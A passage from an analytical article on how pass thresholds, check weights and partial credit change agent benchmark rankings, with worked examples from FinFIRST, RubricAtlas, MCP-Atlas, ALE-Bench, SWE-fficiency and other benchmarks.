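When the pass threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.85, medium effort loses 33 passing runs and high effort loses 18, so medium effort's lead of seven becomes a deficit of eight (7 + 18 − 33 = −8). Runs that score 0.40 or 0.98 don't affect this calculation because their result is the same at both thresholds.

### Seventeenth by mean score, eighth by pass rate

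Qwen Code, another agent program, ranks seventeenth of 19 by mean score when running GPT-6 Sol, but eighth by pass rate. At least eight configurations have a higher mean even though they pass fewer tasks.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the pass rate rewarding complete outcomes instead of partial credit. The results at the higher thresholds support this explanation. Qwen Code clears 0.90 on 16 tasks, one more than Codex with the same model at high effort. Since its best runs match those of a much higher-ranked configuration, its low mean must come from how badly its other runs fail.

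Many of those failures are probably zeros for missing or invalid output, though the published counts of invalid outputs cover other configurations and so can't confirm this. As with the missing answers in FinFIRST, a zero lowers the mean more than a near miss does, but each counts as one failed task. If many of the failures are such zeros, the eighth place is more relevant than the seventeenth to a user who can rerun a task when no usable file appears.

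### What the component minimum adds

The rule that no component may fall below 3 has little effect at a pass threshold of 0.85. Removing it would let five more runs pass and raise the pass rate from 31.72% to 32.06%. Raising the minimum to 4 would fail another 43 runs and lower the rate to 28.78%. Neither change noticeably affects the ranking.

A component graded 2 loses three fifths of its weight. If that component has a share w of the total weight and everything else is perfect, the run scores 1 − 0.6w, which reaches the 0.85 threshold only if w is at most 0.25. A run therefore cannot pass the threshold if a component with more than a quarter of the weight is graded 2, with or without a minimum.

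The minimum protects only the lighter components. It would also protect heavier ones at a threshold of 0.75, where a component graded 2 could have up to about 42% of the weight and the total could still pass. Huang and colleagues tested different minimums only at 0.85, so their result doesn't show that a benchmark with a lower threshold doesn't need one.

### How many runs are near the threshold

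On EverydayBench, 25.7% of runs pass at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.90, so small grading errors could affect many results. When the judge graded the same outputs five times, a run's score typically varied by about 1.4 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.85, that is enough to change the verdict on a run scoring 0.84 or 0.86.

The date of grading can matter even more, because the judge checks claims against live web pages. The mean score of one fixed set of outputs fell from 69.0% to 61.4% in 30 days as the pages changed. A drop that large could turn many narrow passes into fails.

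A threshold matters less when few runs score near it. In *STARGAZER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents use measurements of a star's motion to work out which planets orbit it. A program scores how well the proposed planets match the true ones. To solve a task, an agent must meet a threshold of 0.80 on this score, get the number of planets right, and pass two checks on how well its model fits the data.

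Most match scores are above 0.9 or below 0.5, presumably because an agent that finds the right orbit gets nearly everything right and one that locks onto a false signal gets nearly everything wrong. Only 14% fall between 0.72 and 0.88. Moving the threshold by 10% in either direction changes a model's overall pass rate by less than five percentage points.

Results that are stable across thresholds overall can still shift on part of a benchmark. On Stargazer's medium-difficulty tasks, GPT-5.2 passes 30.0% at the usual threshold and 39.0% at 0.72. It ranks fourth at 0.80 but ties for first at 0.88, where the other leading models' pass rates fall more.

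Liu and colleagues report that the overall ranking is the same at every threshold, but their results by difficulty suggest a small exception. Combined across difficulty levels, those results give Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.3%, GPT-5.3-codex 30.0% and GPT-5-mini 29.8% at the usual threshold. At a threshold of 0.88, GPT-5-mini leads the three with 26.6%. Their scores are too close for either order to mean much.

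A ranking is also less likely to change with the threshold when the gaps between the things being compared are large. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests from records of agents in real use, passes a response when its average grade from three judges is at least 4. Lowering this to 3 raises the pass rate on one group of tasks from 8.1% to 26.8%, but the four groups stay in the same order, with the best about 60 points ahead of the worst under both rules.

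### When a threshold makes a check mandatory

With yes/no checks, a task can have only certain scores, and a threshold between two of them decides which checks an agent may fail. Consider a task with three checks worth 5, 3 and 2 points:

| Threshold | What an agent must pass |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | The 5-point check and either of the others |
| 0.75 | The 5-point and 3-point checks |
| 0.85 | All three |

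At a threshold of 0.75, an agent that fails only the 2-point check still passes, with a score of 0.80. If the designer raises that check to 3 points, failing it leaves 8/11, or 0.73, so the agent must now pass all three checks. The designer may not have intended this stricter requirement.

The general rule is simple. If a check has a share w of the weight, then

the check is mandatory when w > 1 − threshold

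At a pass threshold of 0.85, any check with more than 15% of the weight is mandatory. Even when the weights are equal, adding a check can let an agent pass with a fault that would previously have failed the task. If there are six checks, the agent must pass them all, but if there are seven, it can fail one, because 6/7 is about 0.857.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, provide a case where the weights move the threshold itself. Their benchmark of 300 tasks has a threshold of 0.75 and this formula:

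score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery)

Safety is 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action and 1 otherwise. Recovery measures how well the agent handles tool errors that the testers introduce. They introduced none in the main tests, so every run gets full marks for recovery. A safe run therefore starts with 0.20 and needs a completion score of only 0.6875 to pass, since 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.6875 = 0.75.

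Any check worth more than 31.25% of the completion points is therefore mandatory. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people with that surname. Asking which one is meant is worth 70% of completion, so an agent can't pass without it. Another task, about faulty scheduled jobs, gives 15% for spotting two jobs that conflict and 10% for flagging an outdated one. An agent can miss both and still pass with a score of 0.80.

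If completion and recovery had equal weight, a safe run would need a completion score of only 0.5 to pass. Ye and colleagues recalculated their results on 161 tasks with that split. The correlations they report imply that about three of the 91 pairs of models change order when the 14 models are ranked by average score, but about ten do when the models are ranked by how many tasks they pass in all three runs. Ye and colleagues attribute the larger effect to borderline runs crossing the fixed threshold.

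Changing the threshold while keeping the weights fixed has a similar effect. Moving it to 0.70 or 0.80 reverses at most about five pairs, and moving it to 0.90 reverses about twelve.

Stargazer's threshold for the match score already requires the right number of planets, which its designers seem to have overlooked. The score loses 0.25 for each planet too many or too few, so a run with the wrong number scores at most 0.75 and always fails the threshold of 0.80. Liu and colleagues write that a model may pass on the match score and fail on the number of planets, but their formula makes this impossible. The separate check on the number would matter only if the threshold were 0.75 or lower.

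### MCP-Atlas: three quarters of the expected claims

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks in which agents have to find and use the right online tools. Each task has a list of facts that a correct answer should contain, 4.7 on average. A judge gives each fact 1 if the answer states it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not. The facts count equally, and an agent passes a task if the average score is at least 0.75.

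In one example, a user asks for the abstract of a paper about advertising controls, the start date of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate, and that campaign's locality. Three campaigns tie for the highest rate. The list has five facts: the paper's title, its abstract, the tied engagement rate, the three dates and the three localities. An answer that leaves out the localities, one of the three things the user asked for, scores 0.80 and passes. It would fail at a threshold of 0.90.

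A threshold of 0.75 is stricter on a task with only three facts, because missing one gives a score of 0.67, which fails. The same threshold can therefore allow a missing fact on one task but not on another.

Bandi and colleagues report pass rates at three thresholds for 20 models. These are the six best at 0.75:

| Model | Pass rate at 0.50 | At 0.75 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 89.6% | 82.2% | 71.2% |
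| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 79.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 90.6% | 78.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 76.8% | 61.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 88.5% | 75.6% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2% | 75.3% | 56.4% |

The rank correlation between results at pass thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75 is 0.965 over all 20 models. Bandi and colleagues take this as support for a single headline threshold. Their figures give a correlation of about 0.98 between results at 0.75 and 0.90.

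The overall order is stable across thresholds, but the top ranks change. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads at 0.50 and Muse Spark leads at the other two thresholds, while GPT-5.5 falls from second to sixth between 0.50 and 0.75. The six models are within about two points of each other at the lowest threshold and spread over nearly 15 at the highest, so the stricter rule separates strong models much better. A strict rule can separate weak models less well, since two configurations in EverydayBench pass no tasks at 0.95.

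### What to publish with a threshold

Bandi and colleagues call the threshold "a reporting decision rather than a scoring decision", because the underlying score does not depend on it. That is true for readers only if they can see the scores. The most useful thing a benchmark can publish is therefore the score of every run, along with the verdict and weight for each check. Readers can then apply their own threshold and see which checks it makes mandatory.

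A benchmark that has to keep its tasks private can still publish each configuration's pass rate at a few thresholds above and below the chosen one. A correlation for the whole leaderboard is a poor substitute because it wouldn't show the reversal between medium and high effort. The share of runs close to the threshold is also worth reporting, as is how much a score varies when the judge regrades the same output.

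Readers also need a reason for the threshold. Huang and colleagues explain that 0.85 corresponds to an average grade of 4.25, which they describe as better than good. MCP-Atlas says only that 0.75 is the convention on its leaderboard. An example of a run that barely passes, such as the advertising answer without its localities, would help more than either explanation, because readers could decide whether it should count as finished.

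## CogArena, RubricAtlas and others: whether new weights change the ranking

Changing the weights alters a run's weighted score, whereas moving the pass threshold does not. Several research teams have measured the effect on rankings by keeping the verdict on each check fixed and recalculating the scores with new weights. Some found no change in the ranking, while others got a ranking that only loosely resembled the original.

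The formula for the gap between two agents shows when new weights can change their ranking. It adds up each check's weight times the difference in pass rates. If agent A does at least as well as agent B on every check, no term is negative, so A can't fall behind under any non-negative weights. If A leads on one check and B on another, B moves ahead once its check carries enough of the weight. The two agents tie when that check's share of the total weight is P / (P + F), the same formula as for the completion bonus, where P is now A's average lead on the other checks and F is B's lead on that check.

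The same reasoning works for groups of checks, as long as the weights inside each group stay fixed. In FinFIRST, Wang and colleagues sort the checks into three groups:

| Model | Finding the data (59.5% of points) | Verifying sources (17.0%) | Calculating and answering (23.5%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 89.6% | 82.7% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 88.7% | 81.6% | 85.9% |
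| Kimi K3 | 84.8% | 70.7% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.1% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 80.6% |

Opus 5 leads Sol in all three groups, so no reweighting of the groups can put Sol ahead. Sol still has more strict passes, because the strict pass isn't a weighted sum. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 lead in different groups, and they would swap places if verifying sources carried a little over 19% of the points instead of 17%. Few experts could defend 17% over 20%, so the order of those two models is close to arbitrary.

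FinFIRST also reports an unweighted score, the share of all 701 checks passed. Here are some of the 15 configurations, with their ranks:

| Model | Unweighted | Weighted | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.6% (1st) | 87.6% (1st) | 69.1% (2nd) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% (2nd) | 85.9% (2nd) | 71.5% (1st) |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5% (3rd) | 80.8% (4th) | 59.3% (5th) |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 82.3% (4th) | 81.2% (3rd) | 61.8% (3rd) |
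| GLM-5.3 Flash | 79.6% (5th) | 76.6% (9th) | 56.9% (6th) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.9% (tied 10th) | 76.7% (8th) | 44.7% (12th) |

Going from unweighted to weighted scores reverses the order of six of the 105 pairs of configurations, and going from weighted scores to strict passes reverses ten. The six reversals reflect both the experts' points and a change in how much each question counts. The unweighted score pools all the checks, so a question with many checks counts for more, while the weighted score gives every question 100 points. GLM-5.3 Flash's four-place drop might be due to failing heavier checks or to doing badly on questions with few checks.

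### Two rankings that held

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tests three agents on 70 management-consulting tasks. Each task has about 15 yes/no checks, and a former consultant also grades each response from 0 to 3 on five criteria, such as analytical rigor and format. The score is the average of the percentage of checks passed and the mean grade, rescaled to 0 to 100, but it drops to zero if any grade is 0.

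Asthana and colleagues then tried four other weightings. Three gave the yes/no checks between 25% and 40% of the score, and another weighted each component by how closely it tracked whether a response was good enough to accept. No agent's mean moved by as much as 1.5 points, and the order stayed the same, with OpenAI's o3-deep-research ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. (A few passages of the paper print the reverse order, but its results put o3 first.)

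The trials of different splits could hardly have come out otherwise. With two components, an agent's score moves in a straight line as weight shifts from one to the other, so the published figures show where each line ends:

| Agent | Equal weights | Yes/no checks only | Expert grades only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 61.4 | about 60 | about 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6 | about 54 | about 51 |
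| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.5 | about 37 | about 40 |

The models rank in the same order whichever component gets all the weight, so they also rank in that order under every split between the two. But with only 70 tasks, o3's lead over Gemini is not statistically significant.

Weights at other levels, such as those on types of task, could still change the order. Gemini leads o3 by 68.0 to 59.1 on tasks that demand a complicated output structure. Those tasks make up 26% of the benchmark, and Gemini would lead overall if they counted for about 63% of the score. Removing the rule about zero grades changes the scores more than any of the tested weightings does. It raises Claude's mean by 11.7 points and o3's by only 0.1, but Claude still comes last.

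In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four inexpensive models take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser, ten times each. The score combines three levels: whether the model completed the experiment, how accurate it was compared with people, and whether its answers show patterns typical of human participants, such as cooperating with a partner who has just cooperated.

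The four models ranked in the same order under all four weightings. Fernandez and colleagues also ran a script that presses random keys. The script's scores are in the last row of the table, and the middle two are calculated from its published results on each level.

| Weights: completion / accuracy / human patterns | 15 / 35 / 50 | 10 / 30 / 60 | 20 / 40 / 40 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
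| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | 56.8 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36.1 | 33.9 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 26.4 | 24.7 | 28.2 | 22.8 |
| Random key presses | 31.3 | 26.7 | 36.1 | 18.4 |

The script beats Qwen under three of the weightings and loses to it under the fourth. It always reaches the end of an experiment, which no model does, so it would come first if only completion counted. The ranking of the models therefore looks stable partly because no tested weighting gives completion more than 20% of the weight.

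The order did change once, on a subset of the data. Many sessions ended too early to test for human patterns, and Fernandez and colleagues also ranked the models on only the sessions where at least half of the patterns, by weight, could be tested. On those sessions, Qwen ranks third, or second when only human patterns count. Only 41 of its 100 sessions qualify, so the choice of sessions affects its rank more than the weights do.

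A pattern normally earns 1 if it is statistically significant, 0.5 if it only points the right way and 0 otherwise. On those sessions, three finer scales lowered the models' average for human patterns from 0.49 to between 0.36 and 0.46, but none changed the ranking.

Changing the weights on the ten experiments could more easily reverse the ranking. In a game about combining elements to discover new ones, Kimi K2.5 beats Gemini by 78.3 to 54.8 over the sessions with enough data. Gemini leads by an average of about 10.6 points on the other nine experiments, so Kimi would move ahead if the game counted for more than about 31% of the score. It counts for 10%, so Gemini's first place is fairly safe.

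Trying a few alternative weightings is thus a weaker test than calculating the break-even share, which shows how far a reader's weights would have to differ from the designers' before the ranking changed. A benchmark can look robust because its designers tried only weightings close to their own.

### How RubricAtlas reorders its agents

The ranking is less stable in a benchmark of Chinese financial reports. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten agents write reports on the same 98 tasks. They took the checks from professional analysts' reports on similar subjects and grouped them under analytical questions, such as what gives a company an advantage over its competitors. A question is "consensus" if most of the professional reports address it and "differentiating" if fewer do. Differentiating questions count double, on the grounds that they test deeper analysis.

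RubricAtlas tried seven other weightings while keeping one judge's verdicts fixed. Kendall's τ measures how well each new ranking agrees with the main one. It equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs of agents that change order, and ten agents make 45 pairs.

| Weight on consensus : differentiating questions | τ | Pairs reversed | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.96 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.96 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
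| More weight to questions that fewer analysts address | 0.91 | 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Differentiating only | 0.87 | 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| More weight to questions that more analysts address | 0.78 | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.73 | 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Consensus only | 0.60 | 9 | GLM-5.3 |

When only consensus questions count, GLM-5.3 scores 67.4, Doubao 67.3 and Claude 67.1. Claude leads GLM-5.3 by 54.2 to 51.1 on differentiating questions, so it stays ahead until consensus questions carry roughly 91% of the weight. Doubao rises from seventh to second, accounting for five of the nine reversals, because it covers the standard questions well and the less common ones poorly.

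Most of the other reversals also involve close scores. Third and seventh place in the main ranking are only 1.5 points apart, and Claude's two-point lead over GLM-5.3 is within the margin of error. The low τ of 0.60 mostly reflects how close the scores are in the middle of the main ranking. A reader who wants a strong agent could still rule out the bottom three, which stay at the bottom when only consensus questions count.

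Leaving a check out of a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero. RubricAtlas tested the effect by re-scoring the agents on only the questions found in one randomly chosen professional report per subject. Over 200 such draws, τ averaged 0.69 and the leader changed 24% of the time. When the same number of questions was chosen at random, the leader changed 7% of the time. With ten reports per subject, τ rose to 0.95 and the leader never changed. Writing the checks from a single expert's report is therefore more likely to change the ranking than most of the weightings in the table.

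### Credit for the second-best answer

A benchmark can also vary how much a partly right answer earns. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 115 moderation cases from Wikipedia, Reddit and an online shop. The agent must investigate each case and choose one action, such as approving a refund or banning a user. The best action earns 1 point and an acceptable alternative earns 0.8. For example, if the shop should deny a request, referring it to a human earns 0.8.

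Sakib and colleagues re-scored the decisions, giving credit only for the best action. Spearman's rank correlation between the two versions is 0.94 on Reddit, 0.58 on the shop and 0.33 on Wikipedia.

On the 50 shop cases, the order of two models can change with the credit given for an acceptable alternative. The published figures imply that GPT-5.1 chose the best action 5 times and an acceptable alternative 14 times, while Mistral Small 4 chose the best action 13 times and an alternative 5 times.

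| Credit for an acceptable alternative | GPT-5.1 | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| 0.8 | 32.4% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 36.0% |

The two models tie when an alternative earns 8/9 of a point, or about 0.89. Changing this credit can reverse the ranking only when one model finds the best action more often and the other more often does something at least acceptable. The right credit depends on the shop's staffing. If there are enough staff to review the referred cases, GPT-5.1's caution does little harm, but an overworked team would prefer the model that settles more cases correctly.

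The differences between the sites come from their lists of alternatives. On Reddit, acceptable actions mostly come in pairs that can replace each other, so every model gains about the same amount from partial credit. On the shop, flagging and monitoring an account is an acceptable substitute for three different best actions, so partial credit favors models that flag often.

Human reviewers checked 50 of the partly credited decisions and agreed with the classification in 94% of them. This supports the list of alternatives but not the figure of 0.8. The correlations are rough because they rest on only eight models and 30 to 50 cases per site. On Wikipedia, three models tie at 54.9%, and a single decision could move one of them several places.

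### When correlated checks make weights unimportant

A statistical result from 1938 helps to explain the cases where the ranking stays stable. Samuel Wilks showed that when many measurements are positively correlated, two totals of them with different positive weights tend to be almost perfectly correlated. An agent that does well on one check tends to do well on the others, so moving points between checks changes little.

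A simplified version gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose there are m checks with equal spread across the agents, and every pair of checks has the same correlation ρ. Scale the weights to add up to 1 and let S be the sum of their squares. Then

correlation between the weighted and equal-weight scores = √[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) / (ρ + (1 − ρ)S)]

With ten checks, this gives:

| Correlation between checks | Five checks count double | One check has half the points |
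|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Doubling half of the weights barely changes the ranking, even when the checks are unrelated. Putting half the points on one check changes it a lot unless the checks are highly correlated. Adding more small checks doesn't prevent this, because that one check still carries half the points.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that equal weights on standardized measurements often predict an outcome nearly as well as weights fitted to data, and sometimes better, because fitted weights pick up noise in small samples. This works only if someone has already chosen relevant measurements and knows whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. His argument suggests that benchmark designers usually gain more from time spent choosing good checks than from time spent adjusting their points.

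The consulting benchmark seems to fit the pattern, since its yes/no pass rate and mean grade correlate at 0.80 across responses. In FDE-Bench, the ranking stayed the same under new weights for a different reason. Nearly three quarters of the runs had scores that no weights could change.

RubricAtlas shows that weights can affect the order of the top agents even when scores are highly correlated across the whole leaderboard. Scores on consensus and differentiating questions have a correlation of about 0.88 across all ten agents, mostly because of the gap between the top seven and the bottom three. Among the top seven alone, the correlation is about 0.06, and eight of the nine reversals occur there. A high correlation therefore suggests that the weights are unimportant only if it holds among the agents a reader is choosing between.

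The result also applies only to weighted sums. It may not hold for strict passes, critical checks or score caps, where one failure can cancel the points earned on every other check.

### Can a language model choose better weights?

If weights can change which answer scores higher, some weights should match people's judgments better than others. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the correct one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. They had a language model set the weights by comparing two checks at a time, which is easier than assigning points to a whole list.

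The method, called Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, has four steps:

1. The model sees the user's request and two checks, and decides which check matters more or whether they matter equally. It does this for every pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if both orders agree.
2. A table records each result as a ratio. If the preferred check should weigh α times as much as the other, the entry is α one way round and 1/α the other. A tie is 1.
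3. The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the set of weights that best fits all the ratios together.
4. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model sees its earlier answers and compares every pair again. The new table replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

For example, suppose α is 2 and a request has three checks. If the first matters more than the other two, and those two tie, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. If the first matters more than the second and third, and the second matters more than the third, the weights are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. These last weights can't match all the ratios in the table exactly. If the first check weighed twice as much as the second, and the second twice as much as the third, the first would weigh four times as much as the third, but the table records a ratio of 2.

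Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six collections of paired responses in which one response is labeled as better. They kept the checks and verdicts fixed and counted how often the labeled response got the higher score:

| Collection | Equal weights | Pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.9% |
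| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 76.2% |

The largest improvement was 4.2 percentage points, or 5.79% in relative terms. Asking a model for all the weights at once gave results between 0.9 points worse and 0.8 points better than equal weights. The lead over the best competing method was only 0.2 to 1.3 points.

No set of non-negative weights can rank the better response higher if the worse one passes all the same checks and others too. In that case, the checks are wrong or incomplete. The choice of judge also affects accuracy. On RM-Bench, switching judges raised accuracy under equal weights from 66.8% to 74.0%, a larger gain than pairwise weights produced on any collection.

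The gains are more noticeable when the scores are used to train a model. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on rewards from each set of weights. In a standard comparison adjusted for answer length, its win rate rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with pairwise weights. During training, a model can repeatedly exploit an easy check that is worth too many points, so a small fault in the weights may matter more in training than on a leaderboard.

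Unlike InfraBench's weights, these don't depend on which agents the benchmark tested, because the model sees only the request and the checks. But Yang and colleagues chose α and the limit on contradictions separately for each collection, which may make the results look better than they should. Still, with every tested α of at least 2, their method beat the strongest competing method on average over four collections.

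The evidence also concerns preferences between two written responses, not agents' work. A person comparing two answers may reward clarity, but someone relying on an agent to repair a server cares whether the server stays up. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model comparing the checks may lack the knowledge to do so in specialized fields such as medicine.

The number of comparisons also limits the method. Comparing every pair of 20 checks in both orders takes 380 comparisons. The largest PaperBench tree, with 1,963 leaves, would take nearly 3.9 million unless the model compared only requirements under the same parent. The method is more practical for short lists, where experts could make the comparisons themselves. For example, the seven checks on FinFIRST's question about Meta's advertising revenue make only 21 pairs.

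## ALE-Bench re-scored: whether graded credit separates models better than pass/fail

Two FDE-Bench runs that pass every check both score 1 under any weights, even if one deployed service runs much faster than the other. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that ignoring such differences in quality is a large part of why benchmarks stop distinguishing the best agents. They re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks, changing only the credit the agents' work earned. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, pass/fail scoring turned a ranked top ten into a ten-way tie.

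### Statistical tiers

Ten agents with different scores always get ten different ranks, even when the order is due to chance. Dong and colleagues therefore count statistical tiers, groups of agents that a benchmark can't separate. They work down the ranking from the highest score. An agent joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new tier.

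The significance test compares agents task by task and repeatedly shuffles their names within each task to show how large a gap chance alone can produce. All pairs are tested together, which keeps the chance of wrongly separating even one pair at about 5%.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a benchmark can detect only gaps of 6 points or more. If we group agents scoring 80, 77, 73 and 72 from the top score down, they form two tiers, with 80 and 77 in the first and 73 and 72 in the second. The agents on 77 and 73 land in different tiers although the benchmark can't separate them, so the boundary depends partly on which score the grouping starts from.

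On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks graded pass/fail, the top ten agents are within 3.6 points of each other and form a single tier. The method would detect a gap of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, but the largest gap between agents adjacent in the ranking is 1.4 points. Errors in the benchmark's tests are larger than that, as stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Correcting the verdicts reverses the order of 8 of the 18 adjacent pairs in the top thirty that weren't tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reverses about as many, so the order of adjacent agents is noise.

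Other rules for grouping agents give different numbers of tiers or put different numbers of agents in the top one. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between any two neighbors in the top thirty, yet their rule produces three tiers, or two after correcting for the number of comparisons. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) redrew the tasks many times to see which ranks each agent could plausibly hold, and put 13 of 173 agents in the leading tier. Two agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, since more tasks might separate them.

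### Forty contests without a right answer

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese competitive-programming company. In one, a program receives 1,000 food orders and has two seconds to choose 50 of them and plan a delivery route that starts and ends at the office. Shorter routes earn more points. Nobody knows the shortest possible route, so there is no correct answer to match.

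ALE-Bench totals the agent's score over all test cases and ranks it among the people who entered the original contest. It converts that rank to a "performance" score, typically between 0 and 3,500, and averages the performance scores over the contests. The average human contestant scores about 1,260.

Dong and colleagues scored the same runs of 145 models in four ways. The official performance score separates the top ten models into three tiers. A pass/fail rule, under which a run passes if it does at least as well as the median human contestant, puts all ten in one tier. So does partial credit that rises to 1 at the median human and then stops. Partial credit that continues to rise above the median human restores the three tiers.

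The tie comes from how often the models beat the median human. They do so in 47.8% of all runs. Five of the best models each pass 39 of the 40 contests, so pass/fail scoring gives them the same result on almost every contest. Partial credit for scores below the median human can't separate the best models much either, because they have hardly any runs there.

Graded credit above the median human was enough to separate the models into all three tiers. Dong and colleagues confirmed this by keeping pass/fail below the median and giving graded credit only above it. When they redrew the 40 tasks at random, pass/fail gave one tier every time and the graded score gave at least two in 99.6% of draws. The third tier is less certain with so few tasks.

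ALE-Bench's official score already gave three tiers, so the re-scoring doesn't improve on it. The experiment shows what ALE-Bench would have lost if its designers had used pass/fail, as most agent benchmarks do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench*, a dataset page, shows an even greater loss because it reduces each result to accepted or not. In ALE-Bench, "accepted" means only that the program ran within its limits and gave a valid answer. On that measure, the small models o4-mini (0.98) and GPT-5.4 nano (0.975) finish ahead of Claude Fable 5 (0.96). These figures may reflect how reliably each model writes working code, but they measure almost nothing about the quality of its routes.

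### When credit above the reference doesn't help

The median human is ALE-Bench's reference, meaning the fixed standard at which a run scores 1. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison on every other benchmark they found with suitable data:

| Benchmark | Reference | Runs that beat it | Tiers: official score | Tiers: pass/fail | Tiers: credit up to the reference | Tiers: credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
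| AlgoTune | Standard solver | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ALE-Bench | Median human | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | Expert's speedup | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | Gold medal | 10.8% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR | Human professional | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | 3 | No data |

On AlgoTune and SWE-fficiency, agents try to make programs faster. MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, and the METR tasks compare agents with people's working times. The official scores on MLE-bench and METR are pass/fail. Giving credit for results better than the reference adds one tier on AlgoTune, two on ALE-Bench and none on the others.

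On SWE-fficiency, partial credit below the reference helps most, because nearly two thirds of runs fall short of the expert and differ in how far short they fall. The official score does worst, although it is also graded and has no upper limit. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, chose it precisely so that models could keep gaining after they passed the experts. They divide the agent's speedup by the expert's, so an agent that makes a program 1.2 times faster where the expert made it 5 times faster gets a ratio of 0.24. They then average the ratios r over the 498 tasks with a harmonic mean:

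score = number of tasks / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

with every ratio below 0.001 raised to 0.001. A task where the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, and a task at the floor adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and hit the floor on the last would score 498/1,497, or 0.33. If it made the last program infinitely fast instead, it would score only 1.002. The rule therefore punishes one very bad task severely and hardly rewards work beyond the expert at all.

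Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on eight public submissions in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* The ten worst tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator. For Claude Opus 4.5, the official leader at 0.225, a single task accounts for about a third, and without it the score would be roughly 0.34. Raising the floor to 0.5, so that no task counts more than twice as much as one that matches the expert, changes the rank of six submissions. Opus 4.5 drops from first to third and GPT-5 from second to fifth. Someone who can't tolerate a severe slowdown might still prefer the official ranking, though it mostly reflects how submissions do on their worst tasks.

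Pass/fail already separates the leading models on MLE-bench. *MLE-bench* (2024) counts an attempt as passed if it would have won any Kaggle medal, and current agents win medals in some competitions but not others. Graded credit separates the models less well because extreme values from a few competitions outweigh the rest. Dong and colleagues use an index that is near 0 when the top five models are clearly separated and near 1 when the differences between them are within noise. The index rises from 0.10 under pass/fail to 0.73 with credit beyond the reference.

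The result depends on which medal counts as a pass. *MLE-World* (2026) compared ways of choosing machine-learning experiments on a set of these competitions. More than half of the gold medals came from one task, and twelve tasks yielded none. Even on tasks without medals, the methods differed in the share of human entries they beat, so *MLE-World* bases its conclusions on that share.

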